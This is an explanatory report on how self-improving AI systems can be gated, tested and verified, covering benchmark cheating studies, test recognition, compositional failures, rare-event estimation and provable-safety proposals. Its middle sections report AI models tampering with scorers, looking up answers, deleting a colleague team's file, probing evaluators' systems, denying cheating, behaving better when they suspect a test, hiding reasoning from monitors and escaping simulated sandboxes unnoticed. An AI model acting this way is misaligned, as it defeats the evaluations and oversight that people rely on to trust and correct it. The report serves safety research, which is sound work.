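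The theorem doesn't rule out a gate that is sound but incomplete. Such a gate must reject the candidate above, which then turns out to be good, so the only loss is one missed improvement. Proof-based gates work this way. Moser and colleagues show that any fixed proof system misses infinitely many real improvements, but every candidate it accepts is a real improvement. PACE and the Statistical Gödel Machine also limit only false acceptances, so the theorem doesn't undermine their error limits, although those limits apply only to the measured score.

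Moser and colleagues acknowledge that the first result is close to Rice's theorem of 1953, which says that no program can decide every interesting question about what other programs do. The first result is also a worst-case result, showing that a bad candidate exists for every gate. It leaves open whether a real proposer would ever produce one.

### A measured score that rises while the true score falls

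Both guarantees hold again if the score has a time limit. Suppose a program scores 1 only if it outputs 1 within T steps, and the gate considers a limited number of candidates. The gate can then run each candidate for T steps and check the result. The self-referring candidate would have to run the whole gate inside itself, which takes more than T steps, so it scores 0.

A benchmark with a time limit is a score of this kind, but it can differ from what people want. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates that all raise the measured score and all lower the true one. Suppose there are ten tasks, with a limit of one minute each. The first version solves all ten but takes two minutes over each, so its measured score is 0. Every update makes one task fast and another impossible:

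| Version | Solved in time (measured score) | Solved too late | Never solved | Solved altogether (true score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| After 1 update | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| After 3 updates | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| After 5 updates | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

A gate that never makes a mistake about the measured score would accept all five updates. None of these versions reacts to the gate or tries to deceive anyone. The decline resembles bio-creep in medical software, but comparing every version with the original would not stop it, because the measured score rises with each update.

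Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer time limit. In this example, a three-minute limit would reveal the loss after the first update. This works only for losses that more time makes visible, so it would not have revealed the removed markers.

### How often models cheat

Cheating can account for a large part of a measured score. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks and audited every run for cheating, such as looking up a published solution. The models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. If a harness edit took an agent from no cheating to this average level and changed nothing else, the agent's score would rise by about 15 percentage points. Most of the gates described above would accept a gain of that size if they had a few hundred tasks.

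The strictest instructions not to cheat lowered the models' cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more than before.

The security company Gray Swan measures cheating on more ordinary work. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

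OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, at 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8%. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 8.0% of runs. Because the rate can differ this much between models from the same company, a developer who replaces the model inside an agent needs to measure cheating again.

These figures are useful for comparing models on the same scenarios, but they don't give the probability that a deployed agent will cheat on its next task, because the scenarios are not a random sample of what users ask for. A real workplace may offer more or fewer opportunities to cheat. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, but a model may still recognise that an unfamiliar item is a test.

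Measured rates also miss undetected cheating. For this reason, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, describes the results of its own July 2026 study of cheating on cybersecurity tasks as lower bounds. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models cheated and most did not admit it when asked. In one evaluation, a configuration error had made the task impossible, and the model was so persistent in trying to cheat that it tried to reach AISI's test systems from an outside service, which set off a security alert.

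If an update changes a model's weights, rewarding the model for cheating may lead to worse behaviour as well as an inflated score. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that models that learned to cheat in training later misbehaved in more serious ways, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

### Models that recognise a test

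A model that recognises a test can behave better during it than in use. OpenAI says its newer models can often tell when they are being tested and may then give the answers evaluators expect (AIAIAI.FYI, *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers*, 2026). AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation. The model may not have acted on that thought, and a cautious model might have the same thought during real work.

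If a model acts on such a suspicion, the statistical guarantee can fail badly. Suppose a model does something forbidden in 1% of runs when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 96% of test runs but never in real use, its failure rate is 0.04% in testing and 1% in real use. A gate that requires 2,995 clean runs, to keep the failure rate below 0.1%, would pass this model about 30% of the time, although its failure rate in real use is ten times that limit. If the model recognised every test, it would pass however many runs the gate required.

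Reading a model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable way to find out whether it suspects a test. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on AISI's findings, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to. AISI gives no data on how often this happens in real use.

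AISI also told models to try to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can do, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of its attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The monitor caught nearly all escapes that required the most complex actions.

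This experiment measured what a model can do when told to, with its safeguards switched off. It doesn't show that the model would try to escape on its own after deployment. For a gate, it mainly implies that a lack of alarms is weaker evidence of good behaviour than it was with earlier models.

### Updates that are safe alone and unsafe together

A gate can also approve unsafe updates when none of them exploits the test and no model recognises it. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, give a simple example. One update adds a person named Bob to an authorised group. Another stores the details of a bank account that this group may use. Each update is harmless alone, but together they give Bob access to the account.

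Zhang, Liu and colleagues looked for such cases by testing pairs of updates to different parts of a harness, such as its memory and its prompt. They ran each task with neither update, with each one alone, and with both. They counted a failure only if the first three runs were safe, each update alone left the agent able to do the task, and the run with both updates was unsafe. They found 43 such pairs, and 18 groups of three updates in which each update and each pair was safe but all three together were unsafe. All the updates came from ordinary self-improvement methods, without an attacker.

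In a banking benchmark, 22 of 157 eligible pairings (14%) failed, compared with 19 of 1,243 (1.5%) in a broader benchmark. The banking figure comes from 60 versions of a single task and only eleven updates, so it doesn't show how common the problem is in practice.

Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. A harness with 20 stored versions of each of three components has 3 × 20² + 20³ = 9,200 combinations, and one new version adds 440 more. A gate that tests each candidate as a complete agent, as PACE does, at least runs the new update together with those already accepted. But a dangerous combination of two updates shows up only if a test task uses both. When Zhang, Liu and colleagues tried re-evaluating the whole harness after each change, 6 of the 22 banking failures still got through.

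Their own method keeps a list of updates that might interact and checks a combination when the agent is about to use it. It let through 3 of the 43 failures and added 20 to 33 seconds per task. Checking every action let through only one, but added 81 to 140 seconds per task. These checks reduce the risk during use, but they don't put a statistical limit on the remaining risk.

### Fresh tests, audits and inspection

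Fresh tasks prevent an agent from passing by memorising old ones. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, Xu (2026) had a model edit its own harness over five rounds, with 60 new tasks in each. On separate tasks, two of the four models gained about 5 points, while another model's harness ended up worse than the original. Xu made cheating harder by adding the reference answers only after the agent had finished. A script and other agents checked the records of the evaluation runs and confirmed no cases of cheating.

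These precautions make it more likely that the gains are real. Kouremetis's results suggest that blocking access to the answers is more reliable than telling the model not to look at them. But fresh tasks don't help if the model recognises them as tests. More realistic tasks may help, since inconsistent data or tool responses can reveal that a task is a test, but nobody can be sure that a model has missed every clue.

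Audits of real use avoid this problem because they sample real work. If auditors pick sessions at random afterwards, the model cannot predict which ones they will read. Establishing the same 0.1% limit again takes 2,995 sessions with no detected failures if the auditors notice every failure, and about 5,990 if they notice only half. The results on monitoring suggest that noticing failures will get harder, and AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood.

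An audit also finds failures only after they happen. Developers can reduce the damage by first giving a new version limited access, or by using it internally, where OpenAI already monitors its models. The evidence applies to one version, so the count starts again after every update. This is workable for a model that changes every few months but far too slow for an agent that edits its harness several times a day.

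A candidate harness is much easier to inspect than a candidate model because it consists of code and text, and people or a separate program can read every change before it takes effect. Reading the changes exposed the disabled detector, which no score would have revealed.

People cannot read a neural network's weights in this way. Researchers can train a small classifier on the network's internal activity, for example to detect when a model treats its input as a likely test. The classifier is itself learned, and measuring its error rate requires examples in which people know whether the model did so. Most such examples come from artificial tests, so the classifier may work less well on real deceptive behaviour. If the gate also uses the classifier, a long series of proposals will tend to favour candidates that the classifier gets wrong. It is safer to keep its results from the proposer and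 use them only to decide which candidates people should examine. AISI concludes that no other method can yet fully replace reading a model's visible reasoning.

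## Failures too rare to appear in testing

Auditing 2,995 sessions can establish a failure rate below one in a thousand, but catastrophic failures must be far rarer than that. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that deletes a production database. If a billion people each ran such an agent once, a one-in-a-billion chance of deletion per run would still mean one deletion on average. Aviation engineers had the same problem with flight software in the early 1990s, and some concluded that testing could not solve it.

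### Three billion hours without a failure

A common requirement for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, explain why this is reasonable. A system that just meets the requirement has about a 10% chance of causing at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

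By the formula for clean runs, establishing this limit at 95% confidence takes three billion failure-free hours, which is about 340,000 years on one machine or 34 years on 10,000 machines. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also published in 1993, considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A tester would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see it fail once.

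Butler and Finelli noted that testing becomes feasible if testers can run a system much faster than it runs in real use. This helps with chatbots, because a short answer takes seconds and a developer can run many copies at once. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) note in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that people already send language models billions of queries a day. A large developer could therefore generate three billion test answers, but would also need a way to judge them all. Agents that work for hours are much harder to test, because three billion hours of agent time would cost three billion dollars if each hour cost a dollar.

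Redundancy doesn't avoid the problem either. Suppose three teams separately write versions of the same program, each version fails once in 10,000 hours, and the system uses the majority's output. If the failures are independent, two versions fail together about three times in 100 million hours. But when researchers ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, joint failures were far more common than independence predicts. Butler and Finelli add that even if joint failures happened once in 100,000 hours, a year of testing would probably show none. The same concern applies when one AI model checks another, especially if both were trained on similar data.

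### What prior evidence can add

A Bayesian calculation combines test results with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the tester believed beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini use a gamma distribution with parameters a and b for the failure rate. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another t hours is

((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))^a

A tester who knows almost nothing about the system beforehand can use a prior with a = 1 and b = 0. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system then has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without failing, and a 0.1% chance of running a million.

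Littlewood and Strigini asked what a tester would need to believe before a 1,000-hour test to conclude, once the system passes, that it has an even chance of running a million hours without failure. In one of their examples, the tester already believes the chance is 46%, and the test raises it to 50%. Almost all the confidence comes from the prior belief, so the tester needs good evidence for it.

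A development method's track record is fairly weak evidence. If a method has succeeded n times out of n and the tester started with no opinion, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 92% after ten successes. Those ten count as successes only if each product met the same extreme requirement, which nobody could have shown by testing them.

A proof can support a much stronger prior if it correctly models the product and the product's surroundings. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought there were no problems for which proofs gave practically complete assurance. Verified compilers and kernels have made that view look too pessimistic for programs with a clear specification, but it still holds for learned components.

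Doubt about whether a reliability argument is sound can affect the estimated chance of failure more than the failure rate the argument supports. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) argue in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that engineers should treat such doubt formally, because claims about reliability are rarely certain. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that a system fails less than once in a million runs, but can't say how often it fails if that claim is wrong. In the worst case, it would then fail on every run, so the overall chance of failure on any given run is about 1%.

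Engineers can respond by relying less on the software. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines under which nobody may assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Separate safety mechanisms must provide the rest of the protection.

### A thousand versions

Suppose every version of a self-modifying system must fail less than once in a million runs, and all versions share an error budget δ of 5%, with δ/(k(k+1)) allotted to the kth version. The first version then needs about 3.7 million runs without a failure, the thousandth needs about 17 million, and all thousand together need about 15 billion. At a cent per run, testing the thousandth version costs about $170,000, which a large developer could afford for a major release but not for every edit to a prompt.

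The tests also lose much of their power. A version that fails once in ten million runs has a 69% chance of passing the first test but only a 19% chance of passing the thousandth.

Littlewood and Strigini accept that evidence about one version of a system can count towards the next only if the interactions between its parts are simple and well understood. Conventional engineers often assume that such evidence carries over, because they improve a trusted design in small steps. But reinforcing one part of a mechanical structure can shift the strain to another part that was not built for it. In some large software systems, fixes eventually became as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

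Reliability growth models predict a program's reliability by extrapolating from the failures of earlier versions. Butler and Finelli applied one to a program that failed on 98% of inputs after one bug fix and 0.08% after six. If the trend continued, the program would be reliable enough for a flight-control system after 23 fixes. But the 23rd bug would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years.

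Test evidence can safely carry over to a modified system if the change affects only a known part of the system's behaviour. Suppose an update changes only the code that reads spreadsheets, and one run in 1,000 involves a spreadsheet. If inspection or proof shows that all other runs stay the same, only the spreadsheet runs need new tests. About 30,000 spreadsheet runs without a failure would show, at 95% confidence, that fewer than one in 10,000 such runs fail, which adds at most one in ten million to the overall failure rate. These additions accumulate, so ten such updates could add one in a million. This reasoning does not apply to a new sentence in the system prompt, because it can affect every run.

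A change to the model's weights also affects every run, but if no output is more than c times as likely under the new model as under the old one, the new failure rate is at most c times the old rate. This bound follows from adding up the probabilities of all the failing outputs, so it uses none of the error budget. However, c grows quickly with output length. If each token can be 1% more likely, a 1,000-token answer can be 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000, times as likely. The bound is therefore useful for short outputs, such as a classifier's verdict, but not for long agent runs.

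### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes failures artificially common in simulation, then weights the results to correct for this. The water tank from the first section overflows if its valve fails twice in a row, with a chance of 1/500 each time. Seeing 100 overflows takes about 25 million two-minute cycles. If the simulated valve fails one time in five instead, an overflow happens in one cycle in 25, so about 2,500 cycles are enough. Each valve failure is now 100 times as likely as it should be, so each overflow gets a weight of 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000. The estimate is 1/25 × 1/10,000 = 1/250,000, which matches the true probability of 1/500 × 1/500.

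For a language model, the equivalent of the faulty valve is a less safe copy of the model. Angell and colleagues make one by comparing the model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, then adding the average difference to that activity as the model writes. They weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to write it, compared with the copy. They tested the method on five models, the largest being Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters. It needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

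Their results also show that one answer per request is poor evidence of how often a model fails. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it answered each one once, always choosing the most likely next token. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Even innocent rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to others. An automatic judge classified the answers as harmful or harmless. If such a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, it can't measure failure rates below that.

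Yang and colleagues estimated the probabilities of much rarer events by training a copy of the model to make the failure more likely. This training doesn't require any examples of the failure, only a score that indicates which changes to the weights bring it closer. They tested more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, on GPT-2 Small and a Gemma-2 model with 2.6 billion parameters. When the event was the appearance of a particular token, with a probability between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even counting the computation used for training. On GPT-2, 95% of the estimates for events this rare were typically within a factor of 16 of the true probability.

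The main risk is that the copy makes only some kinds of failure more common. Suppose an agent deletes a database by misreading an instruction once in 100 million runs and by confusing two servers once in a million. A copy that makes only the misreading more common will almost always produce an estimate of about one in 100 million, which is 100 times too low. The estimate is still correct on average, because the rare run in which the copy confuses the servers gets an enormous weight. Yang and colleagues therefore monitor the weights during training, but monitoring can't reveal a kind of failure that never appears in the samples.

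A high estimate of the failure rate is more reliable than a low one. The estimate is never negative and is correct on average, so it exceeds 20 times the true rate at most 5% of the time. If the estimate is one in 1,000, the true rate is above one in 20,000 with 95% confidence, which gives the gate a good reason to reject the candidate. There is no similar limit on how often the estimate is far too low.

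### Splitting a failure into steps

Splitting breaks a rare failure into a series of more common steps. The tank must reach level 3 before it can overflow. A tester can estimate the chance of reaching level 3, then start new runs from there to estimate the chance of going on to level 4. Each chance is 1/500, so the chance of reaching level 4 from the original start is 1/250,000. With 50,000 short runs for each step, the tester sees about 100 successes at each. Nine steps, each with a one-in-ten chance, are enough to estimate a probability of one in a billion.

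*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to text. The method repeatedly moves computation to unfinished answers that seem more likely to end in the failure. It samples only from the original model, so nobody has to train an unsafe copy.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) apply splitting to a network's internal activity instead. The rare event is a chosen token becoming the model's top prediction, and each step brings the token's score closer to the highest one. They used networks with one to four layers and events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Importance sampling over inputs often found no examples of the rarest events and estimated their probability as zero. Splitting largely avoided this, but it sometimes gave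 much too low an estimate because the researchers had to assume a distribution for the internal activity, and the one they assumed didn't fit the extremes well.

All splitting methods need a measure of progress towards the failure. *SCARCE* (2026) learns one from the internal activity of Llama Guard, an 8-billion-parameter safety classifier. It uses Ville's inequality to limit how far the running estimate can rise, but a gate mainly needs protection against estimates that are too low. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) studied two frontier models without access to their internals, but it measured excessive use of computing resources, which has a natural scale.

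For the deleted database, progress could mean getting administrator access, opening the production system and preparing the command. Splitting could work well if the agent reaches the deletion through a series of mistakes. It would be much less useful if a rare cue makes the agent decide on the deletion in a single step, because earlier runs would have made no progress to continue from.

### Forecasting from the worst queries

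Another approach is to measure the most dangerous queries in a small test and extrapolate to a larger number. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, first estimate each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds to it with the unwanted behaviour. They then fit a trend to the ten highest values. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of unusually large observations, suggests that if a probability is written as 10⁻ˣ, each tenfold increase in the number of queries should multiply x by about the same factor. In the following example, that factor is 2/3:

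| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability to expect | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues tested this method on Claude models from 2024. Another model wrote 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and the researchers used 100 to 1,000 of them to predict the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the queries, was too low 72% of the time. The researchers also forecast how often system prompts would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. These answers may not reflect what the model does as an agent.

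The method is useful for deciding where to look more closely. Its forecasts have no stated chance of error, so a gate can't count them toward an error budget. They also reached at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test. Jones and colleagues assume that later queries come from the same source as the test queries, which isn't true when an attacker adapts to the model. A failure with a separate cause, such as a secret trigger phrase, may not follow the trend.

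### Estimating from the inside of a model

The probability of a failure can still be easy to estimate when an input that causes it is too hard to find by searching. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that turns any input into 256 seemingly random bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, but treating the bits as random gives an estimated probability of 1/2²⁵⁶ for that output.

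Wu and Hilton tried to estimate probabilities in small transformers in a similar way. One of their methods records the network's internal activity just before it picks a token and splits each record into two uncorrelated parts. The method treats these parts as independent and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion combinations, enough to estimate the probability of events that never occurred in the samples.

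They compared the combination method with importance sampling on networks of one, two and four layers, for tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They obtained the true probabilities from 4.3 billion runs. Both methods beat direct sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate of the two. Parulekar and Liu later found that the combination method tends to overestimate the probabilities of the rarest events, because uncorrelated parts may still depend on each other. For a gate, overestimates are at least safer than underestimates.

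The combination method is a simple heuristic argument, which estimates a quantity from its causes without proving a bound. Such an argument treats causes as independent until someone finds a connection between them. Suppose a filter misses one harmful request in 1,000 and the model complies with one in 1,000. The first estimate is that both fail on one harmful request in a million. If someone discovers that both tend to fail on requests in the same rare language, the estimate must rise. Unlike a proof, a heuristic argument may stop being valid when people learn more, so a proposer could submit a misleading estimate to a gate by leaving out a connection.

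Wu and Hilton did this work at the Alignment Research Center, which has since moved to simpler networks. The center's *Competing with sampling* describes its shift in 2025 towards a more ambitious goal, outperforming random sampling. Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* presents the conjecture behind this goal, that an algorithm that uses the network's structure can estimate anything at least as well as random sampling can.

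In 2026, the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* presented an algorithm for plain, fully connected networks with random weights. It calculates how an approximate distribution of values changes from layer to layer, without running the network on inputs. For example, if the input to a ReLU follows a standard bell curve, its average output can be calculated without sampling as 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the algorithm sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. Using as much arithmetic as a million samples would take, it could sometimes estimate a probability of one in 100 million to within 30%.

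The algorithm depends on the weights being random. Training creates patterns in the weights that the algorithm doesn't track, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) expects extending it to trained networks to be much harder. If the extension works, ARC would like to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and train the model until the estimate is low enough, according to its *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. This is the only approach here that aims to measure a failure that no search can trigger, but it is the furthest from working on a large model. It would also need a mathematical definition of a catastrophe.

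### Compact proofs

Understanding how a network works can also reduce the computation needed to prove something about it. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) studies small one-layer transformers trained to pick the largest number from a list. With 64 possible numbers, there are 64⁴, or about 17 million, lists of four. Running the network on all of them proves exactly how accurate it is, but this quickly becomes impractical as the lists get longer.

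Such a network works mainly by paying most attention to the largest number and copying it. Researchers can use this in a proof by comparing the attention each number attracts with that of every other number, which takes only 64² = 4,096 comparisons, and then checking the copying separately. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method, in which researchers turn an explanation of the network into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy. If the explanation is wrong, the guarantee still holds, but it is weak.

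Gross and colleagues found that understanding the model better made the proofs shorter, although they could shorten the part about copying only slightly. The guarantee also has to be extremely tight to cover rare failures, because a proof that a model is right on at least 95% of inputs still allows it to fail on up to one input in 20.

The main obstacle was the small errors that the explanation left over, which had no apparent structure. A proof must assume that they add up in the worst possible way. A hundred errors of up to 0.01 each can add up to 1, whereas independent errors of that size in random directions would typically add up to about 0.1. In a large model, the worst case could easily exceed any safety margin, so Gross and colleagues suggest replacing it with a heuristic estimate of the typical case. But this estimate assumes that training has not lined up the errors, and a hidden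 trigger could consist of many small effects that line up on one rare input.

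## Proposals to prove AI systems safe against a model of the world

A proof about a network's outputs can't by itself show that nobody will get hurt, because harm depends on how those outputs affect the world. For aircraft collision avoidance, researchers addressed this by writing equations for how planes and pilots behave. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar approach for AI systems in general, including ones more capable than people.

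### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The proposal has three parts. The world model describes mathematically how an AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks the system against both and issues a certificate, which is evidence that other people can check.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't give a strong enough guarantee. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without its test driver stepping in, they conclude that it probably fails less than once per million miles. That estimate is generous, because at 95% confidence the test shows only that the car fails at most three times per million miles. They are more concerned that conditions can change after the test. For example, other drivers might become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they get used to them.

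A world model makes such assumptions explicit. It can assign probabilities where good statistics exist. Where they don't, as with most human behaviour, it can include a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier must show that the specification holds for all of them.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
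|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the training data contain hidden assumptions | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Human judges' intuitions | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people wrote | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standardised tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Randomised tests built from templates |
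| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physics | Logical formulas with neural networks standing for some human concepts | Automated search for failures, using inputs and outputs |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Rules written by AI, with every part audited by people | The same search, also using internal states |
| 6 | – | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | Sampling that would eventually cover every input |
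| 7 | – | Everything people might want, in every context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | – | – | Level 7, with a known limit on what remains uncovered at any time |
| 9 | – | – | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | – | – | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to check |

Dalrymple and colleagues consider a verifier at level 8 or above necessary for a strong guarantee. Level 9 includes both deductive and probabilistic verification, because a proof that the system never fails is a bound of zero on its chance of failure. A sound bound of one failure in a billion therefore has the same rank as an absolute proof. Level 10 adds only that people can read the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues consider this unnecessary for formal proofs, since a few hundred lines of code can check them.

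Statistical model checking has no obvious place on this scale. It gives a numerical bound, but that bound has a stated chance of being wrong, so it falls short of level 9. A high verifier level also means little on its own, because a level 9 proof about a level 1 world model is only a guarantee about a black-box simulator.

### One car following another

Dalrymple and colleagues use self-driving cars as one of their examples. In a much simplified version, a car follows another on a motorway, and the specification is that it never comes within 2 metres of the car ahead. The world model assumes that the car ahead slows by at most 9 metres per second every second, that the follower can slow by at least 6 metres per second every second, and that its controller makes a decision every tenth of a second.

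Both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second. If the car ahead brakes as hard as the model allows, it stops after 50 metres, while the follower needs 75. The follower is therefore safe if it brakes immediately from a gap of at least 27 metres. If it keeps its speed for another tenth of a second before braking, it covers 3 metres more, so the gap must be at least 30 metres.

A large neural network outputs driving commands. Before any command takes effect, a small checker calculates what would happen in the worst case if the car carried out the command for a tenth of a second and then braked. If at least 2 metres would remain, the checker approves the command. Otherwise it applies the brakes. The certificate is a proof of an invariant, like the one for the water tank. The car starts with enough room to brake, and every approved command leaves enough room to brake, so the specification holds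 whatever the network outputs.

The verifier is at level 9 because the probability of failure is zero relative to the world model. The specification is at level 3. The world model is also at about level 3, because experts can audit it but nobody has derived it from physics.

The planning network only proposes commands, but the checker can't confine the car's other network, which estimates the distance and speed of the car ahead from camera images. The checker relies on these estimates. If the network estimates a gap of 40 metres when the true gap is 20, the checker may approve a command that leads to a crash. The world model therefore needs the further assumption that the estimates are never wrong by more than a certain margin. Proving this for every possible scene would require a definition of every scene that contains a car.

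Engineers can measure how often a world model is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a guarantee over n steps holds with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A self-driving car that processes ten images a second, one per step, goes through 36,000 steps an hour. If ε is one in a billion, the risk that the guarantee fails in a given hour is at most about one in 28,000. Showing with 95% confidence that ε is that low takes three billion independent steps without a failure, or about 83,000 hours of driving. In practice it would take longer, because images a tenth of a second apart are nearly the same and so the steps are not independent.

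A car that updates itself could therefore replace its planning network every day without a new proof of this property, but each new perception network would need new tests.

### Hardware that runs only proved code

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) go further in *Provably safe systems*, calling proof the only path to artificial general intelligence that guarantees safety and control. Powerful software would have to carry a proof that it meets its specification, and hardware would not run any program without one. Secure devices would enforce similar rules on drones, DNA synthesisers and chip factories. Another layer of rules would control changes to the rules themselves, for example by requiring a vote. In a self-modifying system, this layer would govern changes to the check that approves modifications.

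They expect that powerful deployed programs will generally not be neural networks, which look too messy to verify. Neural networks would discover algorithms and write programs and proofs, and the deployed systems would run the resulting ordinary code. Researchers might also extract readable algorithms from trained networks. Nobody has done this for a large language model. Even in the tiny transformers that Gross and colleagues studied, the explanation left many small errors with no apparent structure.

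Dalrymple and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, argue for modeling the world and leaving the network opaque, because a readable model of a system's surroundings may be easier to write than a readable version of the system. The rules of chess, for example, are much simpler than a program that plays chess well.

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that no AI, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. This is true only of the system that the proof describes. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. A specification can also leave out the weakness that matters. Tegmark and Omohundro mention that for 15 years the code that protected US nuclear missiles from unauthorised launch was 00000000. A proof that nobody could launch a missile without the valid code would have been correct even though the code was easy to guess.

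### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into a programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple designed. In early 2024 the programme aimed to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical areas under mathematical guarantees. It also aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper", which would approve or reject the AI's outputs much as the checker does in the car.

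ARIA had set aside £18 million for machine learning teams that would train specialised AI systems for this work. It cancelled this funding in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general-purpose models were improving so fast that they would soon have many of the necessary abilities. He had come to think that ARIA would probably not have selected any of the teams.

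Ammann's revised thesis for the programme, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), moves the £18 million to tools for modelling and proof. Ammann also concedes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The first applications are now in cybersecurity, where an earlier US military programme had encouraging results. In that programme, verified components such as the seL4 kernel withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration in 2025 was a verified firewall for links between parts of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

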